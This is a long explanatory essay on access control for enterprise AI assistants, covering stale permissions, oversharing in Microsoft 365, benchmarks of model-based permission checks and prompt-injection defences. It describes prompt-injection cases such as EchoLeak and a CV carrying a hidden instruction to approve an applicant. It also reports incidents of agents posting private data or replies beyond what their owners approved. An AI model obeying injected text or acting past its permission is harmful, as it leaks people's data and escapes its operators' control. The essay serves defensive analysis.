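$$W_{\max} = T + L + C, \qquad W_{\text{avg}} = \frac{T}{2} + L + \frac{C}{2}$$

which here come to 4 hours 45 minutes and about 2 hours 38 minutes. A firm with 40 such changes a week would have about 105 person-hours of outdated access in that week. Most of it would be harmless, since people rarely leave a team in order to read its files. The exceptions are those who leave on bad terms.

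To keep permissions current, connectors request only what has changed since the last check, because rereading 1.2 million ACLs every five minutes would mean 4,000 reads a second. But the lease didn't change when Ana left the team, so a connector that looks only for changed documents will miss her loss of access. It has to track changes to groups separately.

The delay also depends on where the software stores the copied permissions. If every chunk carries its own copy of the ACL, closing a folder of 5,000 documents means updating about 50,000 chunks. DataRobot, which sells tools for building AI agents, says in its product announcement *Introducing ACL Hydration* that its software keeps the ACLs in a central cache, separate from the index, so that a permission change takes effect without re-indexing. The software also resolves and caches group memberships, and refreshes the ACLs on a schedule,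 "within minutes". The announcement promises that agents will "never serve stale permissions", but a schedule can't guarantee this because permissions can change between refreshes. A five-minute interval would cut Ana's window from hours to minutes, which may well be enough for most firms.

A broken connector is worse than a slow one because, if its password expires, the index may go on using the last permissions it received while every answer looks normal. The firm can guard against this by having the assistant refuse any document whose permissions it hasn't refreshed for, say, 24 hours. Staff will then report the fault quickly, because many of their documents will be missing from the assistant's answers.

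### Letting a language model decide

A fixed rule applies to whole documents, so it can't detect that one paragraph of an otherwise harmless memo gives somebody's salary. It also depends on people having set each ACL correctly. For these reasons, some researchers would rather let a language model decide what each person may see. *LLMAC* (2026) argues that one model could make all the access decisions, based on a person's role, the circumstances of the request and the owner's wishes, and could explain them in plain language. Administrators would describe a role in a sentence instead of maintaining thousands of lists.

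*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a model to enforce permissions by role. The model checks the question against a written description of the user's role, the search looks for text suited to that role, and the same model then checks the finished answer. A separate program tests whether the answer matches the retrieved text. Lacking real company data, the team used 603 spells from the game Dungeons & Dragons, each restricted to certain kinds of character, and wrote 389 questions, of which the system should have blocked 261. Their best model reached 85 percent accuracy and an F1 score of 89 percent (F1 combines the share of its blocks that were correct with the share of forbidden questions it caught). An ordinary filter that matched roles to labels did better, with 91 percent accuracy and an F1 score of 93 percent.

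Lorenzo and colleagues call this gap small, but their figures imply that ARBITER let through about 24 of the 261 forbidden questions and the ordinary filter about five. Each turned away a little over 30 of the 128 permitted questions, so they differed almost entirely in how much they leaked. The filter's five leaks happened because the search passed over the right document or the model answered from its general knowledge, not because the filter mismatched roles and labels. That knowledge includes Dungeons & Dragons but not the terms of a private lease.

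Access rules in real organisations interact, which makes them harder to enforce. OrgAccess, a 2025 benchmark by Sanyal and colleagues, tests how well models handle such rules, using synthetic corporate hierarchies and permissions. According to the summary in *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), even strong models such as GPT-4.1 struggled to follow several access rules at once. GPT-4.1 is now old, and newer models may follow such rules better.

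Training can help a model enforce permissions. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), models trained to take roles into account made the right decision in 75 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the design and the data. The design that reached 97 percent was right only 43 percent of the time when the role code was broken, so a high average can hide a serious weakness. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) reports better results, with trained models refusing nearly 100 percent of unauthorised requests, including those from users with the wrong permission or none.

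In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead enforce permissions after the model has received a document. They gave a model the same question and text under different permission notices and compared its internal states. The differences were concentrated in a few directions. In one model, 13 out of 3,584 directions accounted for 80 percent of the variation. PERMIT adjusts the model's internal state along such directions while it writes, so that a person with lower permission gets a less detailed answer. The test used about 16,000 documents from a medical administration system, with four job roles and four permission levels for each role. Between 0 and 2.5 percent of the answers revealed something beyond the user's level, depending on the settings.

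A 2.5 percent failure rate is very good for a model, and could be useful for hiding one field in a record that a person is otherwise allowed to read, but it would be poor for access control. At Lilli's 500,000 prompts a month, if one prompt in a hundred involved a restricted field, that rate would mean 125 leaks a month.

### Why a success rate differs from a rule

A fixed rule gives the same decision every time it receives the same user, document and permission list. Its mistakes usually come from a wrong or outdated list or a programming error, which somebody can find and correct. The correction holds for every later question. A model's decision also depends on the wording of the request, and nobody can identify in advance all the wordings that will get past it. Retraining the model to stop one of them may change its behaviour on others.

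Users can also try again. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of getting through, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With ARBITER's leak rate of about 9 percent, someone who made ten attempts would have a 61 percent chance of at least one success. At a rate of 2.5 percent, it would take 28 attempts to reach a 50 percent chance. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which is only roughly right, because a model might refuse the same request however it is phrased, and a determined person learns from each refusal. With a working permission rule, the chance of success is zero however many attempts someone makes.

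*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) compared the two approaches using the tools an AI agent may call instead of documents. When the models could see all the tools, they picked a forbidden one in 48.5 to 68.5 percent of 200 tasks. With a written instruction listing the permitted tools, Claude Haiku 4.5 still broke the rule 11.5 percent of the time, and Qwen 2.5 7B largely ignored it. When separate software removed the forbidden tools before the model saw the list, violations fell to zero for every model, because a model can't choose a tool it has never seen. Filtering documents before they reach the prompt works for the same reason.

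Newer models still don't reliably separate authorised requests from unauthorised ones. *SudoBench* (2026) tested ten models on pairs of requests, one authorised and one not. In a test where the unauthorised request came from planted text and the models were given the source of each instruction, they refused 91.2 percent of unauthorised requests but carried out only 58.0 percent of authorised ones. Giving them more information about permissions raised refusals of unauthorised requests to 91.8 percent but lowered completion of authorised ones to 53.8 percent, partly because models misread the list of what they were allowed to do. Grok 4.20 had the opposite fault across the benchmark, completing 79 percent of authorised requests but refusing only 32 percent of unauthorised ones.

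The safest use of a model is therefore as a second check after the fixed rule. The rule decides which chunks may reach the prompt, and the model may then hold back a passage that seems too sensitive, but it can't restore one that the rule has removed. If the model misses a sensitive passage, the leak is no worse than it would have been under the rule alone. Wrong refusals still matter, and if they were as frequent as in *SudoBench*, staff would soon go back to searching by hand. The system also needs a separate check on who else will read the answer, for instance when Ana asks her question in a group chat, and a firmer barrier between clients.

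## Why do employees find too much even when permissions are obeyed?

Permission-aware retrieval checks whether a document's ACL lets the person asking open it, so it can't correct an ACL that is wrong. Suppose a personnel officer at the example firm saves a redundancy plan in a folder created for last year's office move, and all 1,000 employees can open that folder. Ben, the trainee, asks the assistant what his department is planning for next year. The software finds the plan, correctly confirms that Ben may open it, and gives it to the model. Specialists call it oversharing when documents are open to more people than their owners intended.

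### How permissions come to be wrong

SharePoint keeps files in sites, typically one for each team or project. Minasyan (2025), writing for Microsoft in *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, attributes most oversharing inside companies to settings rather than bad intentions. The simplest case is a site whose privacy setting gives the whole organisation access. Sharing links are another common cause, because an employee who wants to send a file to one colleague copies the link SharePoint offers, which may work for the whole company by default. An "Anyone" link also works for outsiders.

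Microsoft also provides a built-in group called "Everyone except external users". Every employee belongs to it, so adding it to a document's ACL opens the document to all 1,000 people, even if the owner chose the other names on the list carefully.

Administrators can easily miss some of these errors. A file normally takes its permissions from its site, but someone can give it separate ones, so a site can look properly closed while one spreadsheet inside it is open to the whole firm. EPC Group, a consultancy that sells clean-ups of this kind, says the hardest single problem is individual files shared with the "everyone" group.

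When nobody reviews group membership, people keep access they no longer need. Someone who joined the "Tarn project" group for a fortnight in 2021 may still be a member, able to open whatever the team has saved there since. A connector that rereads the permissions every five minutes doesn't fix this, because the membership list in the source system is wrong.

Microsoft tells SharePoint administrators that staff don't always check who can open a folder before saving a file in it, and that some prefer sharing with large groups to naming individuals. Staff complain when permissions are too narrow but rarely when they are too wide, so most of the errors left uncorrected over the years give too much access.

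### What kept those files private

Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, recalls that when Microsoft announced Copilot in March 2023, customers' permissions were "an unmanaged jungle" and security came more from obscurity than from planning. Delve, an earlier Microsoft app that brought documents to users' attention, had already proved very good at turning up sensitive ones. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025) blames this on careless permissions, usually at site level, rather than on Delve.

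Obscurity used to protect sensitive files that employees had permission to open. Searching for them was tedious, and most employees never knew there was anything to find. With an assistant, employees can come across a secret without looking for one.

Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* gives the example of Alex, a marketing specialist at a fictional company, who asks Copilot for budgeting information. Few people know about the company's budgeting site, so its owner never set the permissions properly, and Copilot uses the site to answer Alex.

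Ordinary search engines covered such sites too, but the user had to guess the right words. With an assistant, a question about next year's goals may bring up a planning document that contains none of the words in the question. In the TikTok sketch that John wrote about, for example, a fictional employee named Brenda asks Copilot to help with her first-quarter goals, and it tells her, from a restructuring file marked "Don't Share", that her job ends in February.

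Bargury, whose company Zenity raised $125 million in August to monitor companies' AI agents, also told John that Zenity had seen "many cases" of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had access to it. His account is plausible given how permissions go wrong, but John names no company and gives no number, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### How many organisations have the problem

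The most detailed figures come from a survey by Syskit, which sells tools for governing Microsoft 365. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the survey covered 327 people responsible for Microsoft 365 at American and British organisations with at least 500 employees. Some 76 percent of the organisations had deployed or piloted an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data. Only 43 percent had first completed a thorough review of permissions and oversharing, and the rest had done a partial review or none. The article does not make clear whether the 43 percent refers to all respondents or only to organisations with AI agents.

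The respondents also described the state of their permissions:

- 41 percent had SharePoint sites open to all staff without restriction.
- 35 percent said that active users could still reach former employees' files.
- 33 percent had files shared with "Everyone".
- 47 percent named teams, groups and sites without an owner as a key concern.

Some of this is harmless. Everyone should be able to see the canteen menu, for example, and Microsoft points out that many companies have good reasons to share some data widely. The respondents' confidence is harder to justify. Although 83 percent said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data at any moment, only 4 percent could produce a full access report for an outside auditor within an hour, and 55 percent would need a day or longer.

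Syskit benefits if these numbers look bad, and it chose the questions, but the respondents were describing their own work and had little reason to make it look worse. The most dramatic figure is probably the weakest. Ninety percent had experienced or suspected a security incident linked to wrong settings or excessive access in the past two years, but only 39 percent had confirmed one, and the question covered Microsoft 365 in general, not AI.

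A second survey, by CoreView, another supplier of software for managing Microsoft 365, covered what organisations did about the risk. Palmer (2026) reports in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* that two-thirds had delayed or cancelled Copilot. The article first attributes all of these decisions to fear of exposing confidential data, but later gives that reason for 73 percent of them, or about half of all the organisations surveyed. It doesn't give the sample size. Paid Copilot seats doubled in the first half of 2026, so many of the firms that hesitated probably went ahead later.

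Two other sources don't depend on selling a clean-up. Redmond, who writes independent guides to Microsoft 365, described the same disorder from long experience of the product. Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks organisations meet when they deploy Copilot. It sells some of the remedies, but it would lose more if customers put off buying Copilot. Neither source gives a rate, so although there is good evidence that oversharing is common, there is only poor evidence of how many employees have read something they shouldn't.

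### What Microsoft's controls block, and what they cost

Microsoft's blueprint for dealing with oversharing has three phases. In the optional pilot, a few staff use Copilot with up to 100 popular, low-risk sites. The customer then extends Copilot to everyone while it repairs permissions, and afterwards keeps checking them. For customers on a cheaper licence, Microsoft allows two to four days for the pilot.

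The errors are difficult to find. By default, Microsoft's risk assessment runs every week on the 100 most active sites. Those are a sensible place to start because most people's questions will draw on them, but files that were protected only by being hard to find are probably on other sites. An administrator can run further assessments on chosen sites and ask site owners to review who has access. According to EPC Group, the main way of sending these requests is limited to 1,000 sites a month, so a firm with 5,000 sites would need five months to ask every owner. Some sites have no owner to ask, but another tool can identify them so that the firm can archive them or make them read-only.

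While that work goes on, the firm can restrict what Copilot uses. The table shows how each control would affect a file that Ben has access to by mistake.

| Control | Can Copilot answer Ben from the file? | Can Ben still open it? | Cost to people who need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted SharePoint Search | Not unless its site is among 100 approved ones, or Ben has a recent link to the file | Yes | Company-wide search covers less, even for staff without Copilot |
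| Restricted Content Discovery | No | Yes | They lose Copilot and company-wide search for the whole site |
| Restricted Access Control | Not if he is outside a named group | Not if he is outside the group | Anyone wrongly left out of the group is locked out |
| Rule against using labelled files | No, but it may list the file as a source | Yes | Copilot can't summarise the file for them |
| Encryption without the right to copy | No, but it may link to the file | Yes, to read it | They can't copy text from it |

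Only Restricted Access Control corrects Ben's access, because it limits the site to a list of people and overrides any earlier permissions. The others leave the wrong permission in place and restore some of the difficulty of finding the file.

Restricted SharePoint Search takes effect within an hour, but it is crude. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros called it "a horrible but expedient solution". Everything outside the approved list disappears from company-wide search, except files a person owns, has recently used or has received directly, and sites they often visit.

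Restricted Content Discovery does the opposite, keeping everything searchable except the sites an administrator picks. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* warns that overusing it leads to inaccurate or incomplete answers, and that a site with more than 500,000 items may take over a week to disappear from Copilot. The setting can't cover OneDrive, where staff keep their personal work files. At first, users could still find files they had used recently on a hidden site. In July, Microsoft (2026) announced that it was ending this exception and removing the Copilot buttons from those sites.

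The control applies to everyone who can open the site. If the firm hides the personnel department's site from Copilot because 980 people were given access by mistake, the 20 personnel officers who need it also lose Copilot's help with their own files.

#### Labels and the rules that depend on them

A sensitivity label is a tag such as "Confidential" on a file or email. A label can also encrypt the file and set what each reader may do with it. Copilot won't summarise a file for someone who may view the text but not copy it. According to Microsoft, however, the default permission level when a firm sets up encryption is "Editor", which includes the right to copy. If a firm accepts the default, Copilot can still summarise its encrypted files for anyone with that right.

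Files don't inherit the label of the site they're in. If the firm marks the Tarn Foods site "Confidential" and does nothing else, the lease inside has no label. Copilot's chat also doesn't recognise labels and encryption on material that connectors bring in from outside Microsoft's systems.

Data loss prevention (DLP) rules detect sensitive material and block some uses of it. A firm can write a rule that stops Copilot from using the content of anything labelled "Highly Confidential". Microsoft says the file may still appear among the sources under an answer. A title such as "Redundancies, property team" can reveal sensitive information by itself. The rule covers emails only from January 2025 onwards and doesn't cover calendar invitations. It also doesn't affect Channel Agent, an assistant that answers questions in a Teams channel. Changes to the rule can take up to four hours to apply. The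 rule originally covered files only if they were stored in SharePoint or OneDrive, but Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced an extension to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever they are stored.

The rule works only if a person or software has applied the label. If the firm has 10,000 sensitive documents and staff label 70 percent of them, Copilot can still use the other 3,000. Microsoft sells automatic labelling to narrow this gap. It also plans to let firms exclude unlabelled files and emails that its software has classified as sensitive, starting with Cowork, an agent within Copilot. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives the estimated date as January 2027.

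### The Copilot error of February 2026

In February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that a rule of this kind had failed. Copilot Chat had been summarising emails labelled "confidential", although customers had set DLP rules to prevent it. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* dates the first sighting to 21 January. Microsoft blamed an error in its code and changed the configuration for customers worldwide.

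The fault affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Inboxes were unaffected, but Turner notes in *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot* that Copilot could potentially reach whole threads in those folders, including messages other people wrote. TechInformed reports that the public record doesn't show how many customers or emails were involved, or when the defect began.

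Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This fits the known facts, because Copilot summarised users' own emails and showed the summaries to those same users. Ana could have received a summary of a confidential email she had sent, but Ben could not.

TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* calls that defence beside the point, because the customers had forbidden the AI to process the mail at all. The objection has some force, since a firm might have promised Tarn Foods that no AI system would handle its affairs, and the fault would have broken that promise even if nobody new read the mail. According to CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails*, Microsoft also stores Copilot's prompts and responses in encrypted form, along with the sources of each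 answer, and a customer's administrators can view them. A summary of a confidential draft could therefore have been visible to administrators who were never meant to read the draft.

The damage was small because the underlying permissions were correct. If a similar error had disabled the rule for an overshared site, Copilot could have shown the site's files to everyone who had been given access by mistake. A firm that hides its overshared files but leaves their permissions unchanged runs this risk.

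### Does exposure lead to repair?

One view is that the assistant only reveals a fault that was already there. Simon Azzopardi, CoreView's chief executive, told Palmer that the risk had always existed and that AI had made it "visible and urgent". On this view, if staff keep finding things they shouldn't, somebody will report it and the firm will fix its permissions. The opposing view is that the harm comes from people reading the file, and an assistant leads far more people to read it before anyone fixes the permissions.

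Simple arithmetic shows where the two views part. Suppose that without an assistant, one employee in 5,000 would come across the redundancy plan in a year, or 0.2 people at a firm of 1,000. With the assistant, 4 percent ask a question that brings it up, which makes 40 people a year. Each finder has a chance $r$ of reporting it, and the firm closes the file at the first report. If $m$ people would come across the file while it is still sensitive, the expected number who see it is

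$$\frac{1-(1-r)^m}{r}$$

This example uses an $r$ of 10 percent, since most people would rather not admit what they have read. The plan is secret for six months, until the firm announces it. With the assistant, $m$ is 20 and about nine people see the plan. Without it, $m$ is 0.1 and the expected number of people who see the plan is about 0.1, so it would almost certainly have stayed private until the announcement.

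The result is different for a medical record that stays sensitive for 20 years. Without the assistant, about three people find it over that time. With the assistant, about ten do, most of them in the first few months, and the firm then closes access to the file. The assistant therefore leads the firm to fix access to long-lived secrets sooner, but several more people see them. When secrets are short-lived, the assistant causes nearly all of the harm. These numbers are invented, and different ones would change the size of the gap, but the pattern should hold wherever finding a file by hand is slow.

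All of this assumes that employees find the file before the firm does. Before launch, an administrator could sign in with a trainee's rights, ask about pay, redundancies and takeovers, and restrict access to whatever came up. Copilot's effect therefore depends heavily on whether a firm reviews permissions before switching it on, and the Syskit survey suggests that most firms don't do so thoroughly. Delve had exposed the same weakness, yet permissions were still in disorder when Copilot arrived. Redmond, however, thinks the situation is much better now because firms have tools they lacked in 2023.

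Some firms have used those tools to postpone correcting their permissions. Microsoft introduced Restricted SharePoint Search to give customers time to check permissions, and closed it to new users on 31 July 2026. It will stop working on 31 January 2027, with no extensions (Microsoft, *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search*, 2026). Microsoft won't move customers' settings to the replacement, Restricted Content Discovery, which may also require an extra licence, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). If a firm hid sites without correcting their permissions, Copilot may be able to find them again once the old tool stops working.

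## What can still leak when each user's permissions are checked correctly?

Suppose the example firm has corrected every ACL in its 12 stores, and its assistant gives the model only passages that the person asking is allowed to open. Ana asks it to draft an email to Ben about ending a warehouse lease. The search finds the Tarn Foods lease, a partner's memo on what the firm would lose if Tarn became insolvent, and the firm's standard notice clause. Ana is allowed to read all three, so every permission check passes. Ben is allowed to read only the standard clause, so the email could reveal information to him from the other two documents.

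Bhatt and colleagues argue that company assistants should check the permissions of everyone who will read an answer, not just the asker, because answers go into emails, shared documents and group chats. Ana would probably notice if she typed the insolvency figure herself, but when a model writes three paragraphs from ten passages, she may not know which document each sentence came from. Bhatt and colleagues also show that someone who writes to Ana can exploit this. They don't consider her review of the draft a reliable safeguard, because the draft can contain a confidential fact in a form she wouldn't recognise.

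### Checking everyone who will read the answer

Their remedy is participant-aware access control: a passage may reach the model only if everyone involved in the exchange is allowed to open the document it comes from. If $R$ is the set of those people, $P(p)$ the identities that count as person $p$ and $A(d)$ the document's ACL, the software may use document $d$ only if

$$P(p) \cap A(d) \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } p \in R$$

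For the email, $R$ contains Ana and Ben, so the model gets only the standard clause. If Ana copies in a third colleague, the software checks that colleague's permissions too. In a shared document, $R$ includes everyone who can read the file.

If the assistant sends emails without review, it must leave out the lease and the memo. If Ana approves each draft, it can ask for her consent to use them. Asking for consent could work better than having her read the draft, provided the request lists the documents. Ana may miss a trace of the insolvency memo in a finished paragraph, but she is unlikely to miss its title in a list of two.

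The rule is most inconvenient when a recipient is outside the company. Suppose Tarn's property manager asks when the notice period ends, and the answer is in a lease that Tarn signed. The manager isn't on any of the firm's ACLs, so the assistant can't use the lease without Ana's consent, even though the manager already has a copy. Advisers write to outsiders all day, and if Ana had to approve sources for 40 emails a day, she would soon approve them without looking, and the consent step would protect very little. The firm could reduce the number of requests by recording which documents each client already holds, but somebody would have to keep that record up to date.

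Applying the rule also requires knowing who will read the answer. That is easy for an email to Ben and harder for a chat channel, where someone who joins next month may be able to scroll back to today's messages. Like the check on the asker, the rule relies on correct ACLs, as Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge. The redundancy plan that was mistakenly left open to all 1,000 employees would pass the rule's check for any group of them.

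### Leaks without an attacker

In autumn 2026 an AI agent posted its owner's personal finances to his company's Slack. The owner, Shane Mac, is the chief executive of a software company. He told the story to Business Insider, and *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) retells it in detail. Mac had set up a personal "CFO" agent to write a monthly report on his bank accounts. It could read the accounts but not move money, and he told it to report only to him, in a group chat of his agents called "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run it posted the report, which listed his balance, savings and biggest expenses of the month, to a company channel called "Exec-team". His head of product messaged him, assuming he had meant to post the company's balance.

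Mac had connected his work Slack to a different agent, but all his agents shared the same connections. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack*, attributes the leak to agents sharing one cloud computer. Mac was entitled to read his bank accounts and to post in the channel, so a check on the asker would have found nothing wrong. The system would have had to check the readers' permissions to stop the message, because nobody else in "Exec-team" had any right to see his accounts.

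This is one man's account of one mistake, and he lost some privacy but no money. Larger cases follow the same pattern. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, reports that researchers at the security company Glow found more than 13,000 internal images in public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The images came from developers at more than 300 organisations and included customers' billing records and an internal payments console. The developers had asked coding agents to show how things looked before and after a change. GitHub's command-line program couldn't attach a picture to a proposed change, so the agents created public repositories, put the screenshots there and linked to them.

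The firms could easily have missed this. Glow says that 93 percent of the cases were under an employee's personal username, where checks on the company's own GitHub account wouldn't find them, and the usual scanners look for secrets in text, not in pictures.

In March 2026, a different kind of mistake exposed data at Meta. According to The Information, a technology news site, a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum, and the agent posted a reply there without approval. Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, reports that the agent's faulty advice led an engineer to make a large volume of company and user data visible for about two hours to staff who weren't authorised to see it. Meta said that no user data was mishandled. The participant rule wouldn't have helped, because as far as the reports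 show, the reply itself contained no confidential data. The data was exposed when an engineer with the power to change access followed the advice.

### Models trained on company documents

A firm can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the firm's own documents, so that it learns the house style or the details of the work. The firm can't then check permissions document by document, so Bhatt and colleagues propose giving the model only to people who may open every document used for fine-tuning.

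Removing names and numbers from the training text leaves the strategies and policies in place. A filter on the model's output can detect a bank account number, but it can't determine whether a sentence about bonuses came from a document the user isn't allowed to open. Differential privacy is a way of training that mathematically guarantees the result barely depends on any single record. But a pay policy may be spread over hundreds of related documents, and hiding that many at once takes so much noise that the model is no longer useful.

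The strict rule creates a puzzle. If the firm trains one model on all 1.2 million documents, perhaps nobody may use it. The administrator has to choose a set of documents and a set of people together. Take four employees and five documents:

| | Staff handbook | Drafting guide | Property templates | Tarn lease | Pay scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, property lawyer | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
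| Dev, property partner | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ben, trainee | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Carla, personnel officer | yes | no | no | no | yes |

A diagram can show these permissions with people on the left, documents on the right, and a line from each person to every document they are allowed to read. A biclique is a group of people and a group of documents in which every person has a line to every document. Ana, Dev and Ben form one with the handbook, the guide and the templates. Adding the lease breaks it, because Ben has no line to the lease.

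The theorem in the paper is that any biclique gives a safe model: train on its documents, give the model to its people, and nobody gains access to anything they couldn't already open. The proof takes one line, since every person in a biclique may, by definition, open every document in it. The theorem is useful because it turns a vague question about leakage into a search for blocks of "yes" in a table. In the example there are four that can't be made any larger:

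| Who may use the model | What it is trained on | People covered | Documents covered | "Yes" cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | Handbook | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 4 |
| Ana, Dev, Ben | Handbook, guide, templates | 3 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 9 |
| Ana, Dev | Handbook, guide, templates, lease | 2 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 8 |
| Carla | Handbook, pay scales | 1 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 2 |

A model for everybody can be trained only on documents everybody may read, and these are mostly the least useful for training. Adding more specialised documents reduces the number of people who may use the model. Bhatt and colleagues suggest choosing the block with the most cells, which here is the one with nine. That is a reasonable default, but if the firm wants help with leases, the eight-cell model for Ana and Dev may be more useful. Bhatt and colleagues mention giving important people or documents extra weight as a possible extension.

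When the administrator already knows who the users are, the software reads through the ACLs and keeps the documents that all of those users may open. If the administrator hasn't chosen the users, finding the largest block is hard. A firm with 1,000 employees has $2^{1000} - 1$ possible groups, and mathematicians know of no method that is fast in every case. The paper's shortcut relies on companies reusing a small number of ACLs for many documents. For each distinct ACL, it collects all the documents that everyone on the list may open, then adds anyone else who may also open all of those documents. It keeps the largest result. The table has four distinct ACLs, so the shortcut finds the nine-cell block in four attempts. Microsoft uses a version of this in Copilot Tuning, its service for training models on a customer's data.

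Permissions change after a model is trained, and a user who loses access to one of its training documents must lose access to the model. Suppose Ben may use a model trained on 3,000 documents, and each has an independent 0.01 percent chance per year of being closed to him. The chance that he loses the model within a year is $1 - 0.9999^{3000}$, or about 26 percent. Removing one client's documents from a trained model is harder than withdrawing one user's access.

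### A deputy that outsiders can instruct

The participant rule protects against carelessness, but Bhatt and colleagues designed it mainly to counter prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text in a message or document as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of software that scores job applications. An applicant's CV might contain a hidden instruction to approve the candidate, which the model might follow.

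Security engineers have long called this kind of fault a "confused deputy". Someone with few rights gets a program with broad rights to use those rights for them. Ana's assistant has her rights to 80,000 documents, and anybody can send her an email. If the assistant follows instructions in that email, the sender is in effect using Ana's access.

Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers can fix it because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. David C argues that no such fix exists for language models, because a model receives one run of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing inside it separates instructions from material to read. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises accepting that some injections will succeed and limiting what the model can do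 when one does.

The best-known case in an office assistant is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security found and disclosed in June 2025. By emailing an employee, an outsider could get Copilot to give away information from the company's systems without the employee doing anything, according to SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the flaw's entry in the database of the Spanish government agency INCIBE, records a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

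EchoLeak got around Copilot's permission checks by influencing how Copilot interpreted what it read, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. An attacker could therefore use an employee's access to reach data that the employee was allowed to see. Microsoft fixed the flaw before it was made public and said there was no evidence that attackers had used it, according to Dissent (2025) in *Copilot AI Bug Could Leak Sensitive Data via Email Prompts*. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that such a theft was possible in a widely used product, not that one occurred.

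The participant rule is also hard to apply here. When Ana asks her assistant a question, she is the only intended reader, and the outsider's email is one of the passages the search returned. Bhatt and colleagues define a participant as any user involved in the interaction, so it is unclear whether the email's sender counts. David C repeats a simpler rule, from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing text from somebody should have no more rights than that person has.

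Applied strictly, that rule would make the assistant much less useful. If one in ten passages in Ana's mailbox came from outside the firm, and each answer drew on ten passages, then $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65 percent, of her answers would draw on at least one outside passage. For each of those answers, the assistant would have to leave out either the outside emails or everything confidential.

### Filtering the text or controlling where data goes

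Most products rely on making prompt injections less likely to work. Some use software that detects suspicious text, some mark outside text as data before the model reads it, and developers also train models to give less weight to instructions that appear in documents. These measures are cheap, don't require a firm to reorganise its data, and are improving fast. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, cite OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol had a sixth as many prompt-injection failures as a production model from four months earlier.

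Cutting the failure rate from 1.2 percent to 0.2 percent may still leave too many failures. Suppose an attacker writes to all 1,000 employees in different words each time. If every message reaches the model and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success falls from near certainty to 86 percent. The attacker needs to succeed with only one employee who has interesting files. But 1,000 strange emails are easier to notice than one, and David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and actions because attackers usually need several tries before something works. David C is most sceptical about lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can keep rewording a request.

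Of the papers that Xu and colleagues collected up to April 2026, 42 of the 64 on attacks begin by planting text in the document collection, but only 4 of the 56 on defences protect the collection itself. Many of the other defences try to catch planted text later by looking for anything that seems out of place, but newer planted text reads fluently and fits in with the documents around it.

The alternative is to control where data may go, whatever the model has been led to believe. Shim and colleagues built FlowSeal to do this for personal agents that can read someone's mail and documents and write to others. It labels sensitive records with their owner, based on where the data came from rather than on the agent's judgment. The agent can reach its tools only through a separate program, which checks every attempt to write or share something. If the agent tries to put Ana's data on a page that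 Ben can read, the program blocks the attempt or requires consent. A system like this would probably have stopped Mac's bank report, which belonged only to him, from reaching a channel full of colleagues.

The tests covered people trying to coax an agent into revealing someone else's secrets in ordinary conversation, but not prompt injection. In one scenario, a man's ex-wife tries to get his mental health diagnosis from a third person's agent. The most elaborate of the older defences was a written procedure that told the model to check identities and wait for consent. With this procedure, the agent leaked 1.9 to 3.0 percent of the protected items under the attacks the procedure's designers had prepared for, and 43.8 to 75.6 percent under three new attacks from Shim and colleagues. The procedure applied only when the model recognised that somebody was asking for information, and the new attacks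 didn't look like requests. So a low leak rate for a filter or an instruction mainly reflects how well it handles the attacks its testers thought of.

FlowSeal leaked between 0 and 3.3 percent across eight kinds of attack, and the result barely changed with a different underlying model. In a trial with real Gmail and Notion accounts, one of the new attacks obtained 34.7 percent of the items under an earlier defence and none under FlowSeal. Agents using FlowSeal completed 72.4 percent of harmless tasks, slightly fewer than the 75.9 percent for the best of the other defences. These figures come from the people who designed both the system and three of the eight attacks, so outsiders may find gaps that they missed. FlowSeal also relies on a language model in one step, to judge whether a proposed message reveals a protected record. That model receives only the record and the message, not the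 conversation, which makes it much harder to manipulate.

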